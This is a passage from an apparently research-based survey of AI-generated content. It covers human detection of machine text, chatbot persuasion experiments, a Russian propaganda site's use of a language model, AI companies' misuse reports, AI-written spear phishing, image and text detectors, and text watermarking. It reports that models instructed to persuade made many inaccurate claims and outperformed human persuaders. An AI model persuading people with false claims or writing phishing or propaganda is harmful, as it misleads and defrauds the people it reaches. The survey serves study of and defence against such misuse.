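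Many later results are similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether short self-descriptions were machine-written and were right 50–52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine-written ones higher for rhythm and beauty. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In *TURING* (2026), 214 people judged 500 texts of ten kinds, half of them written by humans, and were right about 59% of the time.

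Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. Their participants rated news items on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average for each of six models was close to the middle. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the 2,318 ratings probably include only about 50 of human writing, too few to rule out a real difference between the two. The paper also reports a minimum of five ratings per participant, but 2,318 ratings from 1,054 participants is only about two each. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

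Language models can pass as human even in conversation, where the reader can ask questions. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. The judges' final answers were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, their true accuracy could be well above or below half.

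Practice with language models seems to make people much better at detecting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge English non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The five who often wrote with language models caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had disguised some of the articles.

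The five experts knew which words and structures the models overused, such as "crucial" and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. But the experts' knowledge can go out of date. One expert caught at least 87% of the articles from earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones.

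Five people are a small sample, but *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) also reports high accuracy (87.6%) among 19 annotators working in nine languages. That study was designed to find how well people can do at best, while most of the others tested ordinary readers, so the results are compatible. A propaganda site with thousands of readers probably has a few who can recognise machine writing and warn the rest, but a phishing email usually has only one reader, who may not recognise it.

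### Machine-written propaganda articles

Text may also persuade readers whether or not they suspect a machine wrote it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3's writing with six short propaganda articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian backing. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three versions.

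In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. As a control, they also gave their opinion on the other four topics without reading anything.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
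| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with instructions edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited instructions and the best article per topic | 52.7% |

Without editing, GPT-3's articles thus had about five-sixths of the effect of the originals, and a little human work closed most of the gap. The 52.7% is probably too high an estimate of what a propagandist could achieve, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles by their results in the same survey, while a propagandist would have to choose before knowing the results.

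The originals also set a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. More importantly, the experiment measured agreement right after people read an article the researchers gave them. It does not show how many people would have found the article on their own, or whether readers still agreed a week later.

### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well chatbots persuade people, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings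 and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The effect averaged 9.4 points across all conditions. Conversation had a roughly 50% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then compared several things that might make a model more persuasive:

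- **Size.** Ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Further training.** Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A separate network that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points for openly available models. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions.
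- **Personal information.** Adapting the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.
- **Facts and evidence.** Models told to concentrate on information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive.

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given that many warnings about AI propaganda mention tailored messages. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was much better than personal information did.

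Many of these claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on the subset that both checked. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The extra training that made models more persuasive also usually made them less accurate. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

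This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. The errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

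### Chatbots against human persuaders

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. The models outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points.

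Speed seems to explain much of the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The model's lead over the debaters also disappeared, though the debaters had by then practised against the models.

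The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Conversations about the charity raised the average donation by about 7 pence with canvassers and about 21 pence with the model, compared with conversations about something else. However, the canvassers had to type, and had probably gained most of their experience by speaking to people.

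Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the political issues again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the charity model were no more willing to donate about four and a half months later. A conversation with a model can evidently have a lasting effect, but most of the change in opinion is temporary unless something reinforces it.

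Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. However, they were paid to take part, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to find people willing to talk that long without pay.

### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on, it used a language model to rewrite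 them.

The change was easy to date because the operators left some of the model's notes in the published articles. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats negatively, as instructed. Another named the model as GPT-3, but that is weak evidence of the exact version because models often generate false information about themselves. The operators also appear to have used the model to score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to publish.

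The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues left the two months before the change out of this comparison, because output had fallen in those months and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics, with more on crime, guns and international news. Its operators could now slant articles from mainstream outlets such as Fox News, or translated articles from Russian state media, as they wanted.

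To check whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible.

The researchers cannot rule out that the operators changed other things in September, such as adding staff. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether the model can replace writers, because the site had copied and pasted most of its earlier articles, which already took little labour. The model's main contribution was probably original wording, a consistent slant and access to more sources.

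The site became notorious for more than a dozen invented stories, and the machine-written material served mostly as a backdrop for them. In one of the stories, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A full page of ordinary news may have made such stories more believable, but Wack and colleagues did not measure this.

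### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can see how people use their models, and several publish reports on accounts they have banned. In its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI observed that groups that misuse its models typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But it did edit status reports on other covert operations for the same user, and from these OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The operation evidently did not depend on ChatGPT.

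In June OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably from China, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), some accounts used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. They also used ChatGPT for office work, such as formatting spreadsheets and polishing reports on their own activities. In August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and says it is based in Israel.

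Other companies have reported similar uses of their models. In January 2025 Google reported that influence operations used its Gemini models for research, translation and writing. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on two social networks. The service used Claude to write the personas' comments and to choose when they should comment, share or like. None of the content went viral, though the operators seemed to want steady contact with real users more than a large audience.

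These reports cover only what the companies caught. A careful operator may escape notice, and someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no record with the model's developer. The number of reported cases can also rise because a company searches more thoroughly. The reports show that propagandists use language models and for which tasks, but not how common such use is. They are even weaker evidence of whether audiences believe the text, because an AI company can see what its users write but not how readers later respond.

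### Phishing

Phishing is easier to measure than propaganda, because researchers can count clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing means phishing aimed at a particular person. These are the shares of people who clicked on the link:

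| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI without human help | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

Only 101 people took part, in four groups, so each figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points or so. The emails by the AI and by the human experts both did much better than the ordinary ones, but the experiment was too small to show that the AI was exactly as good as the experts. The large gap between their emails and the ordinary ones probably reflects the personal information in the messages more than who wrote them, since the experts' emails also contained it.

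Newer studies have mostly asked people what they would do. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants made 1,436 judgements of machine-written phishing messages and chose to open the link in 36.9% of them. They rated the most personalised messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 100-point scale. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found the more personal messages less suspicious. They rated machine-written emails slightly more realistic than a separate group rated ordinary phishing examples.

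People may not act as they say they would. Participants who know that a study is about phishing are probably more careful than someone hurrying through their inbox, but they also risk nothing by choosing to click. A victim who clicks still has to enter a password or send money before losing anything, and spam filters stop some emails before anyone reads them.

### Are the fears overblown?

People who worry about machine-written propaganda argue that with it, propagandists are no longer limited by how many writers they have or which languages they speak. Around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people working on a campaign that published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Goldstein and colleagues expect language models to let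 propagandists write many versions of the same story cheaply, even in languages they don't speak. The varied wording would make the articles harder to link to one campaign. Propagandists could spend the money saved on fake accounts and websites.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a shortage of text was never the main limit on misinformation. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. Most of the audience is a small group of very active people who seek out such stories because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Producing more stories does not increase the demand for them or the time people have to read.

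They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would rarely see better-written propaganda, and AI can improve honest journalism too. They cite an estimate that, because reliable news is much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to give misinformation the advantage. They also note that AI does little to reduce the cost of getting a tailored message to the right person.

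Research on ordinary campaigning gives reason to doubt that machine-written text sways many voters. In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay cite 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Simon and Altay conclude that AI did not have the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections. These studies tested human-made campaigns, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but machine-written advertisements have to compete for the same attention.

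The evidence on both sides is fairly consistent for articles and posts. DC Weekly published more and covered more topics, in line with the first argument, but each article was no more persuasive than before, and publishing more does not necessarily mean reaching more readers. The small benefit of personal information in the 2025 experiments also fits the sceptics' view. But demand may limit reach less on sites where software chooses what people see. The "Stolen Faces" videos got millions of views without users having to seek them out.

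AI conversation is a more serious challenge to the sceptics' view. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as speculative. Hackenburg and colleagues now cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations use AI to converse with the public. Their experiments show that such conversations can change opinions more than a written message or a skilled human can. The researchers agree with the sceptics that reaching people and getting their attention remain obstacles, and the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 suggests that a campaign would have to talk to people repeatedly. No study described here has measured whether such a covert campaign changed its audience's views.

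The argument about demand applies least to fraud, which does not need a large or willing audience. If tailored emails trick 5 people in 1,000 instead of 1, a swindler earns five times as much. Simon, Altay and Mercier list scams among the problems that warnings about misinformation may overshadow. Their argument is also based mostly on rich democracies with strong news media, and they accept that AI could do more damage elsewhere.

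## Can software tell what a machine made?

Software can often recognise the output of generators it was trained on, but it misses many of the fake pictures online. In recent tests, the best text classifiers rarely mistook human writing for machine writing, but even a small error rate produces many false accusations when a school or platform checks large numbers of texts. Watermarks and signed records give firmer evidence, but only about content whose maker added them.

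### Traces that GANs leave in pictures

Software can describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns instead of a grid of pixels. Low frequencies represent gradual changes, such as the shading across a cheek, and high frequencies represent abrupt ones, such as the edge of an eyelash. In photographs the high frequencies are usually weak, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

GANs disturb this balance because they start from a small grid and enlarge it several times, a process called upsampling. Each enlargement leaves traces of the smaller grid, a flaw that also caused texture sticking in StyleGAN2. Later layers hide these traces from the eye, but the traces still appear as a grid-like pattern in the frequency spectrum.

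Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, found such patterns in every GAN they examined. They trained a simple classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, to separate StyleGAN faces from the photographs in FFHQ. It was right 75.8% of the time when the inputs were pixels and 100% when they were frequencies. Smoother upsampling made the patterns fainter but did not remove them.

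Ordinary changes to a picture, such as compression or blurring, can weaken these traces. Frank and colleagues also trained a small neural network to identify which of four GANs, if any, had made a picture of a bedroom. Its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 71.9% when they compressed about half of the test pictures, and to 61.4% when they blurred about half. Training the network on altered pictures brought its accuracy back above 93% in both cases.

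Each GAN also leaves a pattern of its own. Digital cameras do something similar, because small manufacturing flaws in a sensor put the same faint mark on every photograph. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for such marks by estimating the content of each picture with a noise filter and subtracting it. They treated what was left, the residual, as the sum of two parts:

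residual = fingerprint + random noise

Every picture from one GAN has the same fingerprint, but the noise varies, so averaging many residuals leaves mostly the fingerprint. Averaging 512 of them shrinks the noise by a factor of about 23, the square root of 512. Marra and colleagues estimated fingerprints for 20 trained GANs and two cameras, then matched new pictures to the closest one. About 90% of the matches were correct, even after light compression.

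Two GANs of the same design have different fingerprints, according to *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (Yu, Davis and Fritz, 2018), because training starts from random parameters and ends at different values each time. Each network therefore processes its pictures slightly differently.

Other methods look for mistakes in anatomy or lighting, which a person can check too. Someone facing a window should have similar reflections of it in both eyes. *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* (Hu, Li and Lyu, 2020) uses mismatched reflections as a sign that a GAN made the image. This works only if both eyes reflect the same light source, which rules out many portraits.

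In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) examined pupils instead. A real pupil is round, or oval from an angle, while StyleGAN2 often gave pupils ragged edges. Their program outlines each pupil, fits an ellipse to it and measures how well the two overlap near the edge. On 1,600 real and 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces, it reached an AUC of 0.91. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

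Eye disease, poor lighting or a partly covered eye can make the program give a wrong result. The test pictures were 1,024 pixels wide, while most of the fake Twitter profile pictures that Yang and colleagues collected were 400 pixels wide. At that size a pupil covers less than a sixth as many pixels, so a ragged edge is much harder to see.

### One GAN as a guide to others

A detector for a single generator is of little use once swindlers switch to another. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a detector could recognise images from generators it had not been trained on. They trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 pictures of 20 subjects, half of them photographs and half generated by Progressive GAN.

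The researchers then tested the classifier on ten other generators. They measured its average precision, which is 100 if it ranks every fake as more suspicious than every real picture, and about 50 if it guesses. The classifier scored 98.5 on StyleGAN, 96.8 on CycleGAN, which can turn horses into zebras in photos, and 88.2 on BigGAN. The researchers suggested that the generators of the day, which all enlarged pictures with convolutions, shared some systematic flaws.

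Classifiers trained on only two subjects averaged 81.3 over all the generators, compared with 91.4 for those trained on 16. Blurring and compressing some of the training pictures at random raised the BigGAN score from 72.2 to 88.2, presumably because the classifier could no longer depend on the most fragile traces. But the same treatment lowered the score on face-swapped pictures from 98.2 to 66.3. *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021) reproduced nearly all the experiments.

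A detector can score fakes higher than photographs and still misclassify many pictures, because its threshold for calling a picture fake may be in the wrong place. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) ran the classifier on StyleGAN2 pictures and measured an AUC of 0.97 but an accuracy of only 74%, because many fakes scored higher than the photographs yet still fell below the threshold. When the pictures were resized and compressed as on social media, accuracy dropped to 55%. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) had already concluded in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real-world use.

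### Why these detectors failed on diffusion images

In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested Wang and colleagues' classifier on images from latent diffusion. It correctly identified 99.6% of the real photographs but only 3% of the fakes, so its overall accuracy was about 51%.

The classifier had learned to recognise the traces of a GAN, and it called every image without them real. Ojha and colleagues describe "real" in this case as a sink class. This was enough during training because every fake came from the same kind of GAN, so the classifier did not have to learn what photographs have in common.

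Researchers disagree about whether diffusion images contain the repeated patterns found in GAN images. Ojha and colleagues found none in the spectra of images from the two diffusion models they examined. Corvi and colleagues, using a different noise filter, found strong spectral peaks in images from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, and much weaker peaks in images from DALL-E 2 and the OpenAI model that beat GANs in 2021. The peaks may come from the autoencoder that latent diffusion uses to enlarge its compressed grids, since this is also a form of upsampling.

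Traces from one diffusion model don't reliably help a detector recognize images from others. When Corvi and colleagues trained a detector on Latent Diffusion, it classified resized and compressed pictures from Stable Diffusion with 99.7% accuracy but those from DALL-E 2 with 50.4%. Detectors set up with diffusion images can also fail on pictures from generative adversarial networks. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested five such detectors on pictures from StyleGAN. Two were right about 95% of the time, and the other three about 50%.

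Ojha and colleagues proposed detecting fakes with features from CLIP, a vision transformer that OpenAI had trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, not to detect fakes. Their program stores the CLIP features of many real and fake pictures, and gives a new picture the label of the stored picture whose features are most similar. When all the stored fakes came from Progressive GAN, the program was about 26 percentage points more accurate than the older classifier on pictures from diffusion models and DALL-E.

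### Tests on pictures from the internet

Researchers usually make the fakes for tests of detection software themselves, in large batches from known generators. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The 1,975 images all contain realistic faces, and many have been resaved, cropped or covered with text.

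Three openly available image detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 in their original tests and 0.52 to 0.56 on this collection. One was a version of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP detector, which now classified nearly every picture as fake. The best commercial image detector did much better, at 82% accuracy. When it flagged an image as fake it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The best commercial detectors reached 78% accuracy for video and 89% for audio, though the audio figure is probably too high because commercial detectors had helped to label the recordings.

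Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They based this on how often their own labellers agreed with each other and did not measure accuracy directly. The labellers also had an advantage over the software, because they could look for a picture's original source.

Detection has become harder as generators have improved. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images and an equal number of real photographs with false captions. Users of X had identified the AI-generated images in Community Notes, which they attach to misleading posts. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right 70% of the time. A specialised detector called RINE caught 75% of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Its false alarms hardly changed, so the newer fakes were harder to recognise.

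In the most recent of these tests, *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used news stories and fact-checks to find 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of photographs accepted as genuine.

| Kind of detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
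|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Language models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose models that accept images (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Best single system, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 2% | 79% |

Scores on older tests were a poor guide to these results. One classifier averaged 95% on eight earlier collections but 61% on this one. Another scored 94% on Chameleon, a collection of very realistic pictures from creative websites, but 63% on this one. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports 86% on Chameleon for a detector in use on a social network, but the second classifier's drop is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

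The general-purpose models did better partly because they used information besides the pixels. Kimi K3's response to a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, for example, included the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped screenshots down to the picture, the image classifiers detected 5 percentage points more of the fakes, while the general-purpose models detected 13 points fewer. The general-purpose models' drop was largest where cropping had removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and the text of the claim. Context is useful in practice, but because the models used it, their scores overstate how well they can classify a picture alone. Some models' training data may also have included the images or articles debunking them.

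Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited photographs, and in 17 cases most of the detectors classified both versions as real. One edit had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that someone submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard, and no detector distinguished the edited version from the original.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

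Rare fakes cause the same problem for software as for super-recognisers: most alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose that 0.03% of profile pictures on a social network are synthetic faces, which is within the range that Yang and colleagues estimated for GAN portraits on Twitter. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures. Among a million accounts:

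- 300 have synthetic faces, and the detector flags 270 of them.
- 999,700 do not, and the detector flags about 9,997 of them.

Only 270 of about 10,267 flags, or 2.6%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.027%, far below that of any image detector in the tests above.

The same detector would be very useful to a fact-checker. If half of the pictures people send in are fake, more than 98% of its flags are correct. Published accuracy figures are usually based on such an even mixture, so they do not show how well a detector would perform on a whole platform.

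Combining evidence helps. If a second detector were equally good and made independent mistakes, both would flag 243 of the synthetic faces and only about 100 of the others, so 71% of the joint flags would be correct. But real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' test, at least three-quarters of the systems missed the same 37% of the fakes. A platform can also consider several posts together, as the social network with the Chameleon result did when it looked for accounts that posted AI images excessively. People can then check the flagged pictures by eye, as Yang and colleagues did.

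### Detecting text by its perplexity

A language model usually picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its text tends to have low perplexity, especially when the detector measures it with a similar model. People choose unexpected words more often. The simplest detector, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), calculates the average log probability of the tokens and classifies a text as machine-written if the average is high enough. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within a text.

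People also write predictable text, particularly if they have a limited vocabulary. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays but flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which adapts the study. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

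Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the essays' perplexity fell and the detectors flagged many more of them. Limited vocabulary therefore seems to explain much of the flagging, although the simplified essays were no longer entirely human-written.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, later reported that its false-alarm rate was noticeably higher for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. The paper mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors also misjudge autistic people's writing. It adds that an accusation is hard to contest because an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, which nobody can check against evidence, whereas plagiarism software can produce the copied source.

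### Trained text classifiers

The leading commercial detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, use neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine-written text, and do not rely on perplexity alone. Pangram trains its classifier on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones, so the classifier has to learn differences in style rather than subject.

These classifiers now make few mistakes on ordinary human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, which should have contained almost no machine-written text. Pangram flagged 2 (0.01%), while an openly available detector flagged 1,593 (8%). In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 machine-written texts correctly. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of around 1%, but the result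 is consistent with the larger study.

Machine-written text is harder to detect in languages other than English. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the web study's machine-written texts in other languages, and the open detector caught 36%.

Text that people and machines wrote together is harder to classify. Both companies' detectors have a "mixed" category for it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors labelled few of these essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's false-alarm rate about tenfold. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero called 108 of 500 newspaper articles human that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI. At least one of the two detectors must have been wrong about each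 of those articles, but nobody knew who had written them.

Detector companies report very high accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) quotes GPTZero's claim of 99.76% accuracy with a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. At that rate, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays would still wrongly flag about 80. A detector can also be almost perfect overall and still fail often for a minority of students whose writing was rare in its training data. A flag can be a reason to look at a student's drafts or talk to the student, but it is weak grounds for punishment.

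### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

If language models come to write exactly as people do, no detector can work. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculated how close a model has to get before detection becomes unreliable. They used the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources, machine and human, give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For any detector:

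AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output is 0.2, a detector's best possible AUC (area under the ROC curve) is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

The bound follows from the definition of TV. A detector flags a set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Adding up these limits over all false-alarm rates gives the formula.

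Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose some feature of style appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of a person's, and that this is the only difference between them. For one sentence, TV is 0.2. In 100 sentences, the model would use the feature about 60 times and the person about 40 times, so a detector with a threshold of 50 would be right about 98% of the time. For 100 sentences, TV is about 0.96, and the bound on AUC rises to 0.999. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that any difference, however small, makes detection possible with enough independent samples.

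Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. A single comment or short phishing email may contain too little evidence, while a long report or an account with hundreds of posts may contain plenty. Sentences in one text are not independent, so real texts would need to be longer than the reply's example suggests. Its proof also concerns the best possible detector, which would have to know exactly how the model and the person write. The low error rates of commercial classifiers suggest that the difference between machine and human writing is still large in texts of ordinary length.

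### How a text watermark works

A developer can also create a difference on purpose. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark text while a model writes it:

1. Before each new token, the program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary in two, and marks one half.
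3. It adds a small bonus to the scores of the marked tokens, then picks a token as usual.

The division of the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens changes with every token, so readers don't notice any favoured words. If the only candidates are one marked and one unmarked token, and they are equally likely, adding 2 to the marked token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) raises its probability from 50% to 88%.

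To check a text, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the marked tokens. A person who has never seen the key will use marked tokens about half the time. In 200 tokens, that means about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the text contains 140, then:

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.7

The count is 5.7 standard deviations above what chance would produce. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high and raise a false alarm. Unlike a classifier's error rate, this false-alarm rate is calculated from the watermark's design and should not depend much on whether the writer is a native speaker, though heavily repetitive text can make the calculation inaccurate.

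This test is also less reliable on short texts. If a 50-token text has the same share of marked tokens, 35 of them, z is only 2.8, a score that about one in 400 unwatermarked texts would reach by chance. The watermark is also weak where one next token is far more likely than the rest. After "The capital of France is", a bonus for other tokens would rarely displace "Paris", and a larger bonus would produce wrong answers. Computer code and factual lists therefore carry a weaker signal than essays.

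### SynthID

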